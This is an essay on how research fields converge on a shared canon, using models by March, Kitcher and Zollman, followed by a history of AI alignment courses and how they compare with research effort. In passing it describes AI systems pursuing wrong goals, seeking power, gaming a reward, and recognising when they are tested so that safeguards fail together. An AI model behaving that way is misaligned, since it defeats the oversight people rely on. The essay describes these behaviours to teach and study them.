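|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Carla | No | Yes | No | 1 |
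| Textbook after one period | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |

The textbook starts blank, so all three know more than it contains and none of them can learn from it. If $p_2$ is 0.5, the majority's answer to each question enters the textbook with probability $1-0.5^3$, or 87.5 per cent. Suppose all three answers enter it.

Now only Ana knows more than the textbook, and they disagree only about working hours. In each period the textbook has a 50 per cent chance of changing to her answer. Meanwhile, Ana adopts the textbook's wrong answer with probability $p_1$. If she does so before the textbook changes, nobody believes the right answer any more, and it can never return. If both change in the same period, the textbook still gets the right answer. Its overall chance $P$ of getting there therefore satisfies

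$$P = p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)P, \quad\text{so}\quad P=\frac{p_2}{1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

The chance is 53 per cent if people learn quickly from the textbook ($p_1 = 0.9$) and 91 per cent if they learn slowly ($p_1 = 0.1$). The drawback of slow learning is that once the textbook is right, Ben takes ten periods on average to catch up, instead of about one.

March found the same pattern with 50 people and 30 questions. Slower training led to more accurate beliefs in the end, and the best results came from a code that learned quickly from people who learned slowly. But when people learned quickly, a slow code did better than a fast one. March doesn't explain this in detail, but a fast code probably adopts the early majority's mistakes and passes them to everyone. The example with Ana can't show this effect because it begins after the textbook's content is settled.

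A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a group whose members all learned at the mixture's average speed. Before the group reached agreement, the fast learners knew more, but the slow learners contributed most of the improvement. March points out that nobody has an obvious reason to learn slowly when others learn fast. A student who keeps doubting the standard course may be useful to the field but still get a poor mark.

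Newcomers can have the same effect as slow learners. In March's model, people left at random and recruits with random beliefs replaced them. A moderate amount of this turnover improved the code when people learned quickly from it, but turnover made the code worse when they learned slowly. The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some of what they knew was not yet in the code. March warns that this benefit would shrink considerably if an organisation chose recruits whose beliefs already resembled the code. The phage course's entry test may have selected such recruits.

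Turnover matters even more when reality changes. In another version, each correct answer had a 2 per cent chance of reversing in every period. Without turnover, the code improved at first, then got worse until it was no more accurate than guessing, because everyone agreed with it and so nobody could correct it. If a tenth of the people left in each period, the code stayed moderately accurate.

The model's least realistic assumption for a young field is that the code can identify whose beliefs are more accurate than its own. If the textbook's authors can't tell that Ana is the best informed, they go on following the majority, and slow training preserves her correct belief without helping it spread. The model also exaggerates the harm of fast agreement, because in the model a lost belief can return only if a recruit happens to bring it. Real researchers can revive a rejected idea, as Lwoff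 did with lysogeny.

March gives another argument for variety, which applies when being the best matters more than being good on average. Suppose the quality of untrained researchers' work follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a breakthrough needs a score of 2. Training raises the mean to 0.5 but halves the standard deviation, because everyone works in a similar way. The chance of at least one breakthrough is then 90 per cent among 100 untrained researchers but 13 per cent among 100 trained ones, even though the trained researchers' work is better on average. The result depends on how much training reduces the spread, which nobody has measured in a young field. March quotes the chemist Michael Polanyi, who credited the survival of one of his theories to his "initial ignorance of the powerful, false objections" to it.

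### Dividing people between two methods

A field may need to divide its work even when everyone correctly agrees about which method is better. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models and guess. Each chemist has a better chance with crystallography, so they all use it, but only model-building would have worked.

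Kitcher assumes that extra people help a method a lot at first and less later. If $n$ people use method $i$, their chance of success is

$$p_i(1-e^{-kn}),$$

where $p_i$ is the method's chance with unlimited staff and $k$ measures how quickly extra people help. To keep the algebra simple, he also assumes that the methods can't both succeed, so the field's chance is the sum of the two. With $N$ people in total, the best number to assign to method 1 is

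$$n=\frac{N}{2}+\frac{\ln p_1-\ln p_2}{2k}.$$

Suppose there are 20 chemists, $k$ is 0.2, and with unlimited staff one method would have a 60 per cent chance of success and the other 30 per cent. The formula gives 11.7, so about 12 chemists should use the better method and eight the worse one.

| How the chemists choose | Better method | Worse method | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
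| Each picks the better method | 20 | 0 | 58.9% |
| Each tries to win a prize | 15 | 5 | 76.0% |
| A planner divides them | 12 | 8 | 78.5% |

The twentieth person on the better method adds only a quarter of a percentage point to the field's chance of success, while the first person on the other method adds more than five. A course that convinced all 20 students to use the better method would therefore lower that chance, even though everything it taught was true.

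The middle row shows Kitcher's solution, which relies on chemists' ambition. If a method works, each of its users has an equal chance of winning a prize, so crowded methods are less attractive. Chemists move between methods until nobody can gain by switching. With these numbers, ambitious chemists do nearly as well as a planner could. But they need to know roughly how likely each method is to work and how many people are using it. They must also be able to switch, which is difficult for someone who has learned only one method.

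Kitcher also gives the example of Joseph Priestley, who with a few other chemists still defended phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly release, in the 1790s. Kitcher accepts that this was probably unreasonable of Priestley but thinks it was good for chemistry to give the theory every last chance. Another of his examples is Alexander du Toit, who defended continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents. Nobody could be certain in advance that drift would turn out to be real and phlogiston would not.

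### Kuhn's case for commitment

Kuhn thought that a field can study its subject in depth only if most of its members stop arguing about foundations. Once researchers studying electricity had accepted Franklin's theory, they no longer had to justify their basic concepts in every book. They could design special equipment and study a few phenomena in far more detail. If half of them had kept working on rival theories, each group might have been too small to do this.

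Kitcher's model can represent this argument with a different assumption, that a method achieves little until enough people use it. If it needs $M$ people to reach its full potential, its chance of success with $n$ people (up to $M$) is

$$p_i\left[3\left(\frac{n}{M}\right)^2-2\left(\frac{n}{M}\right)^3\right].$$

Suppose each of the chemists' methods needs eight people. Assigning ten people to each then gives a 90 per cent chance of success, compared with 60 per cent if all 20 use the better method. But if each method needs all 20, dividing the chemists equally reduces the chance to 45 per cent, so they should all use the better one. Kuhn's argument is therefore strong when useful work needs more people than a divided field can provide, but weaker when a small group can make progress, as Lwoff and Gutmann did with one bacterium under a microscope.

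A field can also get stuck on one method because trying another takes several people. If a method needs eight people and all 20 chemists use the better of two methods, each has a 3 per cent chance of the prize. A chemist who switches alone has only a 1.3 per cent chance, but four who switch together have 3.75 per cent each, so they gain by switching. Kitcher concludes that a laboratory head who can move a whole group may make a field more flexible. A lone student who finishes a course with doubts about the standard method can't move a group.

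### How bad luck spreads through a group

Kitcher's ambitious chemists work on a method they consider worse because they hope to win a prize. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman shows that a group can stay divided even if everyone honestly pursues what seems best, as long as they don't all see the same results.

In Zollman's example, four medical researchers put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent. Only the last two think the new treatment is probably better, so only they test it. It is in fact better, but both tests happen to give a result that would occur 40 per cent of the time if it were better and 60 per cent if it were worse. After sharing both results, the four put the chance at 18, 30, 32 and 46 per cent. All four now use the old treatment, so they learn nothing more about the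 new one. The probability that both tests mislead them in this way is $0.4^2$, or 16 per cent. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the chance at about 56 per cent and tested the new treatment again.

Zollman simulated larger groups with a model that two economists had developed. The old treatment is known to work 50 per cent of the time. The new one works either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent of the time, and nobody knows which. Each researcher starts with a random degree of confidence in the new treatment and uses it if that confidence is above 50 per cent. In every round, a researcher treats 1,000 patients and then updates on their own results and those of their contacts. After $s$ successes in $n$ trials of the new treatment, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that it is better by

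$$\left(\frac{0.501}{0.499}\right)^{2s-n}.$$

Someone who is 52 per cent confident that the new treatment is better, and then sees it succeed 484 times in 1,000, drops to 49 per cent and gives up on it. Such a result is quite likely, because chance alone typically moves the number of successes by about 16 in either direction. The simulation stops when everyone has returned to the old treatment or everyone is more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new one is better.

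In Zollman's simulations, researchers arranged in a circle who saw only their two neighbours' results found the better treatment more often than those who saw everyone's, but they took much longer. Zollman also tested every network of up to six people and found the same trade-off between reliability and speed. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks had so few connections that removing any one would have split the group. In such a network, a bad run of results reaches only a few people, so someone else usually keeps testing the better treatment.

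Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*) repeated the simulations with a wider range of values and found that the benefit of less communication is usually tiny or absent. With ten researchers and 1,000 patients each, the circle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and was zero at success rates of 52.5 per cent or more. The advantage also shrank as the group grew or each researcher treated more patients. Less communication helped only when small groups with little data compared two nearly equal options.

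Rosenstock and colleagues also suggest two ways to keep an alternative under study that are better than withholding data from researchers. Some people can go on testing an option that looks worse, or the field can demand more evidence before it drops one. In a 2016 preprint, they called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation", though they left this phrase out of the published abstract. However, they agree with Zollman on the more important point that a group needs a variety of beliefs for a while. For a course, this is a reason to introduce students to rival approaches and not to keep students of different approaches apart.

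### Experiments with real groups

Laboratory experiments on communication have given conflicting results. Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, asked people to guess numbers and showed them their neighbours' guesses and scores. Groups made up of local cliques did better on problems that needed broad exploration, while groups with more long-distance connections did better on problems that needed less exploration. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts later found that well-connected groups did better even on difficult problems.

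In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) had 180 data scientists choose which variables to include in a statistical model. One problem had 14 variables, which gives 16,384 possible combinations. In each of eight trials, two groups worked on the same problem for 15 rounds. Members of one group could copy the four best solutions in the whole group, while members of the other saw only the solutions of four neighbours.

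After the first round, the average solution in the well-connected groups was 69 per cent better than in the less connected groups. By the end, the less connected groups had won all eight trials, and in four of them they had found the best possible solution, which no well-connected group did. Both kinds of group explored equally often, but the well-connected ones soon settled on a few fairly good solutions and explored only near those.

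The experiment's rules made this more likely. If a new solution scored worse than the old one, the software restored the old one, so participants could not accept a temporary loss to reach something better. Every solution also got an accurate score immediately, which rarely happens in research.

How people copy each other may explain much of the conflict. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) found that well-connected groups do better when people copy the most common solution they see, while poorly connected groups do better when people copy the best performer. If so, a course that presents one successful research group as the model to follow is riskier in a closely connected field than in a scattered one.

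### How large fields settle on a canon

In the simulations, large groups rarely went wrong, because each researcher could use more people's data. Real researchers can't read everything. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Chu and Evans argue that this makes large fields settle on a fixed canon. When too many papers appear, readers understand each one by relating it to well-known work, and new ideas crowd each other out before enough people notice them. Chu and Evans tested this with about 90.6 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and 1.8 billion citations, in ten large fields, according to Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021).

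Their measures included how unequally papers share the citations, how much the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changes from year to year, and how many papers ever reach the top 0.1 per cent. In large fields, a few papers receive a very large share of the citations, and new papers seldom become highly cited. Those that do seldom get there by gathering attention gradually.

A paper may cite a classic in order to attack it, so citing the canon doesn't necessarily mean believing it. Fields also grow older as they grow larger, and Chu and Evans acknowledge in their supplementary information that they can't rule out that time drives both trends. A small field might also try several approaches and find a fruitful one, which then attracts more people. In that case agreement would have caused the growth, as Kuhn would expect, and the fixed canon might be a sign of success.

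An early lead may also help an idea last. In *Anatomy of Scientific Evolution*, Yun, Kim and Jeong (2015) studied scientific terms in English books published between 1800 and 2008. Terms that only just passed a threshold of early use could last much longer than those that fell short of it. In their explanatory model, terms that became common slowly tended to have more "innate strength" than those that did so quickly. But innate strength is a quantity in the model, so this doesn't show that slowly adopted ideas are more often true.

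### When waiting pays

Kitcher also considered a field that must choose between two theories. Suppose one theory has a 55 per cent chance of being true and the other 45 per cent. If everyone commits to the likelier theory, the field gains 10 if it is true and loses 10 if it is false. If the field instead divides its people between the theories, it has a 50 per cent chance of settling the question. That would be worth only 6, because some people will have worked on the false theory. If the question stays open, the field gains nothing. On average, committing is worth $0.55 \times 10 - 0.45 \times 10 = 1$, and dividing is worth $0.5 \times 6 = 3$.

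| What changes | Value of committing | Value of dividing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 3 |
| The evidence favours one theory by 80 to 20 | 6 | 3 |
| A wrong commitment costs 2 instead of 10 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Research has only a 10% chance of settling the question | 1 | 0.6 |
| Settling it later is worth 1.5 instead of 6 | 1 | 0.75 |

Delay therefore makes sense when the problem is hard, meaning the evidence doesn't yet clearly favour one view. In Zollman's simulations, too, the circle helped only when the two treatments were almost equally good.

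For fast agreement to hurt a field, mistakes must also be hard to reverse. Delbrück's group soon accepted lysogeny, so its early agreement against it did limited harm. Psychologists went on using the null ritual for decades, partly because textbooks, editors and students' habits all supported it. A field can make mistakes easier to reverse by keeping a few people who know the rejected approach well enough to teach it.

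If each experiment provides little evidence, unlucky results can easily lead a field to drop the better view, so it should collect more results before it decides. But if research is unlikely ever to settle the question, splitting researchers between views takes up their time without bringing an answer closer. In March's model, too, slow training helps only because the organisation can eventually identify who was right.

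The field must also have enough time. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that mechanisms that keep a field diverse can do harm when they stop it from agreeing quickly on a successful theory. In Rosenstock and colleagues' results for groups of 100, a little extra accuracy took far longer to reach. Researchers who saw everyone's results found the better treatment 99.1 per cent of the time and took 20 rounds on average. Those in a circle always found it, but took 1,977 rounds. A field that needed an answer within 500 rounds would be better off accepting the slightly higher risk of error.

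## What have newcomers to alignment been taught?

AI alignment's closest equivalent to March's official code is a course that began in 2021 as preparation for a reading group in Cambridge. Its organisers have rewritten it so often that people who took it a few years apart may have quite different ideas of the field.

### Learning without a course

In 2020, people who asked how to learn about alignment were usually told either to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to talk to researchers. The forum mixed important essays with half-finished ideas, and beginners couldn't easily tell them apart. Researchers had to explain the same basics repeatedly, and people who were afraid of looking foolish often didn't ask them.

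The Cambridge group, which read technical papers, had a similar problem. Newcomers couldn't follow the discussion and left, while the regulars kept explaining the basics. So Dewi Erwan, who later co-founded BlueDot Impact, started work on a curriculum with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at the university. Ngo asked himself what would have helped him most as a beginner. He built the course mostly from existing essays, papers and videos, partly because he had no time to write many new ones. An earlier project called RAISE had tried to produce its own teaching material and failed. Its founder later thought that the use of existing material was the main difference between the two projects. But it also favoured ideas that someone had already explained well.

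The course moved online because of the pandemic, and 230 people from around the world applied for the second round. The organisers called the course AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle a wide range of tasks about as well as people can. Some self-taught researchers objected that serious newcomers could teach themselves too. March's results give this objection some support, because people who read alone each formed their own picture of the field. The organisers thought this wasted time, and wanted newcomers to start from a shared framework that they could then criticise together.

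### From a reading group to 10,000 students

BlueDot Impact, founded in 2022, took over the course. Its *About us* page lists 400 participants for 2022, 900 for 2023 and 3,500 for 2024. By 2026 it had raised $71 million, and more than 10,000 people had taken its courses. These participant counts include courses on AI governance and biosecurity, so fewer people have studied alignment with BlueDot.

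BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, the page advertising its current course, calls the organisation's courses "the main entry point into the AI safety field". BlueDot has an interest in saying so, but other groups' choices support the claim. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2023), a charity that supports local groups interested in doing good effectively, pointed those groups to Ngo's curriculum. Another group's *Technical AI Safety Reading List* credits the Cambridge syllabus for all its content. *I made an AI safety fellowship* describes how an organiser adapted BlueDot's teaching materials into slides and offered them to others to adapt. BlueDot's figures don't include any of these groups' students.

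### Four versions of one course

The first half of the archived 2022 curriculum, compiled by Ngo, covers why AGI could be dangerous, and the second half covers technical proposals for making it safe. After a week on AGI itself, students learn how an AI could end up with the wrong goals. In outer misalignment, the designer chooses a reward that doesn't express what people want, as with the vacuum cleaner that earned points for collecting dirt. In inner misalignment, the reward is right but the AI learns a different goal. Suppose a trainer rewards a robot for fetching a particular mug that is always on the top shelf. The robot may learn to fetch whatever is on the top shelf, and nobody will notice until someone moves the mug. Students also learn about instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal would give a capable AI reasons to seek power.

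This framing assumes that AGI will pursue goals on a large scale. In late 2021, a participant from the first round pointed out that the revised required readings no longer questioned this. Ngo agreed and swapped in a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that examines the assumption. In the archived version, Carlsmith's report is back among the optional readings, though students still discuss whether it is useful to say that a chess program has the goal of winning.

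Later versions kept some of this structure. For early 2023, the table is based on *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* by the facilitator Reynolds (2023). The last two columns are based on BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) and the list of units in its *The technical challenge with AI*.

| Topic | 2022 | Early 2023 | March 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's progress and future | Week 1 | Week 1 | Session 1 | Mostly in a separate course |
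| Why alignment is hard | Weeks 2–3 | Weeks 2–3 | Session 2 | Unit 1 |
| Learning from human feedback | Week 4 | Part of week 2 | Session 3 | Unit 2 |
| Scalable oversight | Week 5 | Weeks 4–5 | Session 4 | Included, but has no unit |
| Interpretability | Week 6 | Week 6 | Session 5 | Unit 4 |
| Evaluations | No week | No week | No session | Unit 3 |
| AI control | No week | No week | Part of session 6 | Unit 5, on minimising harm |
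| Agent foundations | Part of week 7 | Alternative to governance in week 7 | None | None |
| Governance | Part of week 7 | Default in week 7 | Session 6 | Separate course |
| Careers and projects | Part of week 7, then week 8 | After the taught weeks | Sessions 7–11 | Unit 6 |

The early 2023 course framed the problem much as Ngo's archived version did, but gave outer and inner misalignment a week each. By March 2024 the course covered both in a single session. Before that, students spent a session imagining the arrival of powerful AI. In one role-play, only the students know that in 24 hours a fictional company will release an AI that can do many people's jobs. Later they hear that North Korea has stolen it. The danger comes from the hasty release and the theft, and the AI's own goals hardly matter.

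The next session included something close to one of Kuhn's exemplars. Each student researched a real case of an AI that misbehaved and taught it to a partner. Some partners then explained the case to the whole group and classified the misalignment as outer or inner. Students liked this kind of activity, and it probably helped them remember the two categories. But the categories don't suit every failure. For example, two AI systems might each do exactly what their owners want and still escalate a conflict with each other.

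The course changed more in 2025. BlueDot Impact (2025) explained that its staff had concluded from OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, that AI was advancing faster than their courses allowed for. They interviewed more than 50 experts, who recommended very different strategies, from government control of AI training to full decentralisation. BlueDot settled on "defence in depth", an approach from nuclear and aviation safety, and described five layers of protection: preventing the training of dangerous models, detecting danger, constraining what models can do, making society able to withstand attacks, and adapting to the changes AI brings.

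In this framing, giving an AI the right goals is one safeguard among many. Suppose each of three safeguards stops 90 per cent of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all fail for the same reason, perhaps because the model can tell when someone is testing it, as many as one in ten could get through. People who expect a very capable AI to defeat every safeguard at once will therefore find the approach less reassuring than people who expect independent failures.

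BlueDot Impact moved much of the argument about whether AI is dangerous into a separate course, *AGI Strategy*, which it strongly recommends but does not require. Its technical course now takes 30 hours, over either six weeks or six days. For the unit on evaluations, students read about how one company (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta) tests its models.

### How agent foundations disappeared

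Agent foundations, the most theoretical of these topics, was gradually dropped from the course. In Ngo's plan for early 2022, it shared a week with interpretability under the title "Other paradigms for safety work". By the archived version, interpretability had its own week, while agent foundations shared one with governance and careers. In 2023 groups could choose it in place of governance, and Reynolds's group did, though he preferred governance. The archived syllabus in BlueDot Impact's *Agent foundations* (2023) still lists it as a unit, but BlueDot left the topic out when it next ran the alignment course, in March 2024.

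In October 2024, BlueDot Impact published a guide to topics that the course had left out, explaining that eight part-time weeks couldn't cover everything. The guide calls agent foundations "in some ways" the basic science of alignment. It also says that the field has no agreed definition of alignment, and that future AI systems may not resemble the neural networks that most of the course was about. These are good reasons to teach agent foundations, and the only reason the guide gives for leaving it out is lack of time.

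There are other reasons to leave out mathematical theory, though. If powerful AI arrives within a few years, the theory may come too late to help. Many beginners would also get little from one week of it, and might wonder why they had to study it. These arguments are fairly strong for a course that mainly prepares people for jobs, but weaker for one that introduces a field, because students can't decide whether an approach is worth pursuing if they have never heard of it.

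The removal probably affected fewer students than the table suggests. Agent foundations came near the end of the 2023 course. In *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, BlueDot's curriculum designer, Jones (2024), estimates that only 44 per cent of participants attended the last taught session, and some of those were in groups that had chosen governance. But optional reading is a poor substitute for a place in the syllabus. Jones found that an optional resource rarely had more than 20 readers among the participants, so the October guide may not have reached many people either.

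Other approaches besides agent foundations also lost their place in the curriculum. In the plan for early 2022, students read about inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI works out what people want from how they behave, and about a cooperative version that Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley proposed. This work is closely related to the example of the robot that asks before it throws out a box of papers. By October 2024, BlueDot's list of omissions included inverse reinforcement learning and shard theory, whose supporters think that AI systems learn many separate drives, each of which becomes active in certain situations. A student who learns to ask which goal an AI has acquired may find it hard to see how shard theory fits in.

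### Practical reasons for the changes

Some topics entered the course partly for reasons that had little to do with their scientific merit. In BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024), Jones's team explained why it had added a session on AI control, robustness (making models resist inputs designed to make them misbehave) and unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model). Researchers were actively working on these topics, and participants had asked about some of them. Control had also fit awkwardly in the governance session, and the course had only seven sessions when most of BlueDot's courses had eight.

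A few months later, the team considered taking control out of the course again, according to Jones (2024) in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, because participants saw it as the least relevant topic in the new session, there were few good resources on it, and later sessions didn't build on it. Control is now one of the five topics that BlueDot advertises for the technical course. If the team had cut it in 2024, many newcomers would have missed a line of work that BlueDot soon considered central.

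Interpretability had the opposite problem. Its readings got the highest ratings in June 2024, but the session also drew the most complaints, because several participants found the material very hard. Only the session on what alignment is had readings that averaged 4 out of 5 or lower. Some facilitators thought the course was unclear about its focus on catastrophic risks, and Jones agreed. Most of the participants BlueDot interviewed could explain the main techniques, but they often failed to grasp how serious the risks could be. One facilitator suggested that the techniques didn't help people understand how to address the fundamental problems of alignment. This fits Jones's finding that students learned the proposed solutions better than the problem.

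Discussion didn't always bring out disagreement. In March 2024, facilitators asked students to vote on statements such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs". Jones found that students in the first groups "agreed probably too much", and the team tried more controversial statements during the week. The course may not have caused this agreement, since students who choose the same course may well agree before they arrive. Either way, organisers can't assume a discussion group will supply the rival views missing from its reading list.

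Ngo explicitly warned readers of Alignment 201, a more advanced curriculum he published in October 2022, not to assume "that there's a consensus about the usefulness of any given research direction". He also advised most people to get more experience with machine learning before reading the full curriculum, so many beginners probably never saw the warning.

### Introductions that resemble the Cambridge course

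MAIA, an alignment group at MIT, runs an eight-week reading group that still uses the old name, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026). The summer 2026 version starts with AI's progress, then covers outer misalignment, inner misalignment, threat models, oversight, interpretability, governance and careers. This order is close to Ngo's in 2022, and in some ways closer to it than BlueDot's own course is now. It has no week on agent foundations either.

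The MIT organisers have changed the details, however. Between MAIA's spring and summer versions, they added evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, to the week on interpretability and evaluations. That week's reading list includes the essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, and students must make the strongest case for and against relying on interpretability to detect deception. So a group can keep the Cambridge structure and still teach students to doubt one of its most popular topics.

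*Self-study*, a list of courses for people learning on their own, includes a much shorter introduction from Google DeepMind, with 75 minutes of recorded talks and exercises. The DeepMind course begins with evidence that AI is on the way to advanced capabilities, then argues that an AI might plan towards a misaligned goal. Ngo's students met much the same arguments in 2022. DeepMind's researchers could have got them from Ngo's course or directly from the sources he used.

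### Introductions with a different starting point

Harvard's first course on AI safety, CS 2881r, began in autumn 2025. Its lecturer, the computer scientist Boaz Barak, announced in Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) that it would concentrate on measurement and scale. He argued that AI researchers can usually improve whatever they can measure, but that safety is hard to measure because it often depends on a system's worst behaviour. He wanted students to ask whether each problem and each remedy would get better or worse as AI systems grow. His list of possible questions includes whether the goal of alignment should be following instructions, having good values or something else. Ngo's curriculum also raised such questions, but Barak's students didn't need to start from the idea of an AI with the wrong goal.

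To apply for a place in *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025), students had to reproduce a version of an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in other ways. During the term, groups presented their own small experiments in class, including ones that failed. The course's entry requirements include proofs, probability and information theory. Like the entry test for the phage course, these requirements favour people with particular skills.

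Barak also works part-time on alignment at OpenAI. Midway through the term, in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, he acknowledged a possible conflict of interest and listed seven confirmed guest lecturers from outside the company. They came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three organisations that mostly test or study current AI systems, so their employers varied more than their approaches.

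Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, created a course that starts from safety engineering. According to the review *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, the course covers risk analysis before robustness and monitoring. Students learn the bow-tie model, a diagram with an accident in the middle, its possible causes on one side and its consequences on the other. An engineer can use it to decide where to put safeguards without first asking whether the machine has goals. The Center also has a textbook and a course that ends with four weeks of projects. Prize-winning projects have covered attacks on groups of AI agents and China's prospects for centralising computing power, so its students evidently work on much more than misaligned goals.

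*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week course that 35 engineering students took in 2024 at the Shibaura Institute of Technology in Tokyo. The lecturers start with how AI models work and how present-day products fail. Students learn about machine learning before safety, then plan how to test for a risk such as a chatbot that invents facts. They do no programming. The lecturers use the terms outer and inner alignment and call agent foundations a pillar of the field. In week 4, a guest speaker lectures on corrigibility, which means an AI's willingness to let people correct it, and on agent foundations, which BlueDot stopped teaching in 2024.

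Specialists can still study theory elsewhere. In *Learning Theory Online Course*, Gergely and Kōshin announced a six-week mathematics course as a first step towards mathematical work on alignment, but they aimed it at people with the skills of a university mathematics student. Someone who might enjoy agent foundations but has never heard of it is unlikely to sign up.

### How standard is the first course?

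Tan and colleagues looked at courses at Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, along with BlueDot's. They found that the university courses shared three parts: how AI models work, safety topics (such as robustness, interpretability and alignment), and practice in evaluating models. They chose the courses as illustrations, so the finding may not hold for all courses, but it fits the syllabi from BlueDot, MIT and Harvard, which all include interpretability and evaluations.

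The courses differ more in how they state the problem. Students at MIT learn about an AI whose goals are wrong, students at Harvard about a property that is hard to measure, and Hendrycks's students about a hazard that engineers must manage. Barez's five-day course at Oxford (*AI Safety and Alignment*, 2025) included the social side of alignment. A student who took all four would hear about many of the same techniques but get different reasons for using them. The student might also hear from the same people, since Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was a guest lecturer at both Harvard and Oxford. BlueDot also quotes his praise on its course page.

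Most newcomers who take an alignment course probably take BlueDot's or one adapted from it, so what they are taught varies less than you would expect from a list of syllabi. Barak's course had 65 students, according to Harvard's evaluation (2025), while BlueDot trained 3,500 people in 2024 alone. Even if only a fifth of those had studied alignment, that would be 700 people, more than ten times Barak's class.

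Even so, most people who took the Cambridge course had already read a book or a few blog posts about AI safety, and nobody has counted how many researchers entered the field without any course. BlueDot's course also changes much faster than a textbook. Samuelson revised his textbook about every three years, while BlueDot added a session on control and two other topics within three months. The 2022 and 2026 syllabuses both covered interpretability, but by 2026 the course had dropped agent foundations and added a whole unit on evaluations.

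## Is alignment research converging on what its courses teach?

BlueDot's technical course no longer covers agent foundations, and it has one unit each on evaluations, interpretability and AI control. If the course influences what researchers work on, they should be converging on those three topics.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the nearest thing to a census. The reviewers collected more than 3,000 links to papers and posts from the year to November 2025, used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, and sorted about 800 by hand into about 70 research agendas. For most agendas, they also guessed how many people work on them full time. The table totals those guesses by area.

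| Area | Full-time staff | Place in BlueDot's 2026 course |
|---|---|---|
| Training current models to behave well | More than 500 | Unit 2 |
| Interpretability | 380–930 | Unit 4 |
| Evaluations | At least 360 | Unit 3 |
| Scalable oversight | 20–80, not counting debate between AI systems | Included, but has no unit |
| AI control | 5–50 | Unit 5 |
| Theory | 14–73, not counting agent foundations | None |

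These totals are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each agenda, and the same person can appear under several. A reader also found that one entry listed papers under titles that did not exist, although the links led to real work. But the gap between theory and interpretability is too large for such errors to explain easily. Arb Research gives no staff estimate for agent foundations but names eight people who work on it. Even if the true number were 100, and the other theory estimates were at the top of their ranges, the lowest estimate for interpretability would still be more than twice the theory total.

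Research therefore resembles the course in what it leaves out, but less in how it divides effort among the topics it covers. BlueDot gives AI control and learning from human feedback a whole unit each, yet at least ten times as many people train current models to behave well as work on control. Most of the people training models are on company teams that prepare them for release, which companies would need whatever a course taught.

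It is also hard to tell whether the field is converging or was always like this, because the reviewers change their categories from year to year. Their list also grew from about 300 links in 2024 to 800 in 2025. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by about 20 per cent a year, which would have taken the list only to 360, but the reviewers say they also searched harder. Some convergence has happened well outside introductory courses. Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, felt for a decade that he and his colleagues were drifting apart, until in spring 2025 they seemed to have "arrived at a shared space".

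### How many people work on aligning superintelligence?

In June 2026, two people who work on AI safety, but say they don't work on alignment, published *PSA* (2026). The post warned that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people, and it started an argument about how to count those who do. The exceptions they named were the Alignment Research Center, probably a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered researchers at universities or working independently. They classed most other safety work, including capability tests, control and policy, as indirect.

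One commenter put the number at a few hundred, counting people who study today's models in ways likely to matter for later ones, for example by making them more honest or working out how to supervise them on hard tasks. Another asked why debate research at Google DeepMind counted as alignment when similar work on current models did not. A third suggested separating methods meant to work at any level of capability from methods for the first superintelligent systems, which might then help align their successors.

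The two sides probably have much the same researchers in mind. They disagree about whether lessons from current models will still hold for much more capable ones, and counting researchers can't settle that. A newcomer who learned only one definition of alignment could easily think the other side had its facts wrong.

### Ethics and research with people

Alignment researchers also have limited contact with AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination by systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for terms typical of either field, then had a language model remove false matches. Of the 6,442 papers left, about 45 per cent used only safety terms, 46 per cent used only ethics terms, and fewer than 10 per cent used both. They also found that 83 per cent of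 co-authoring collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two.

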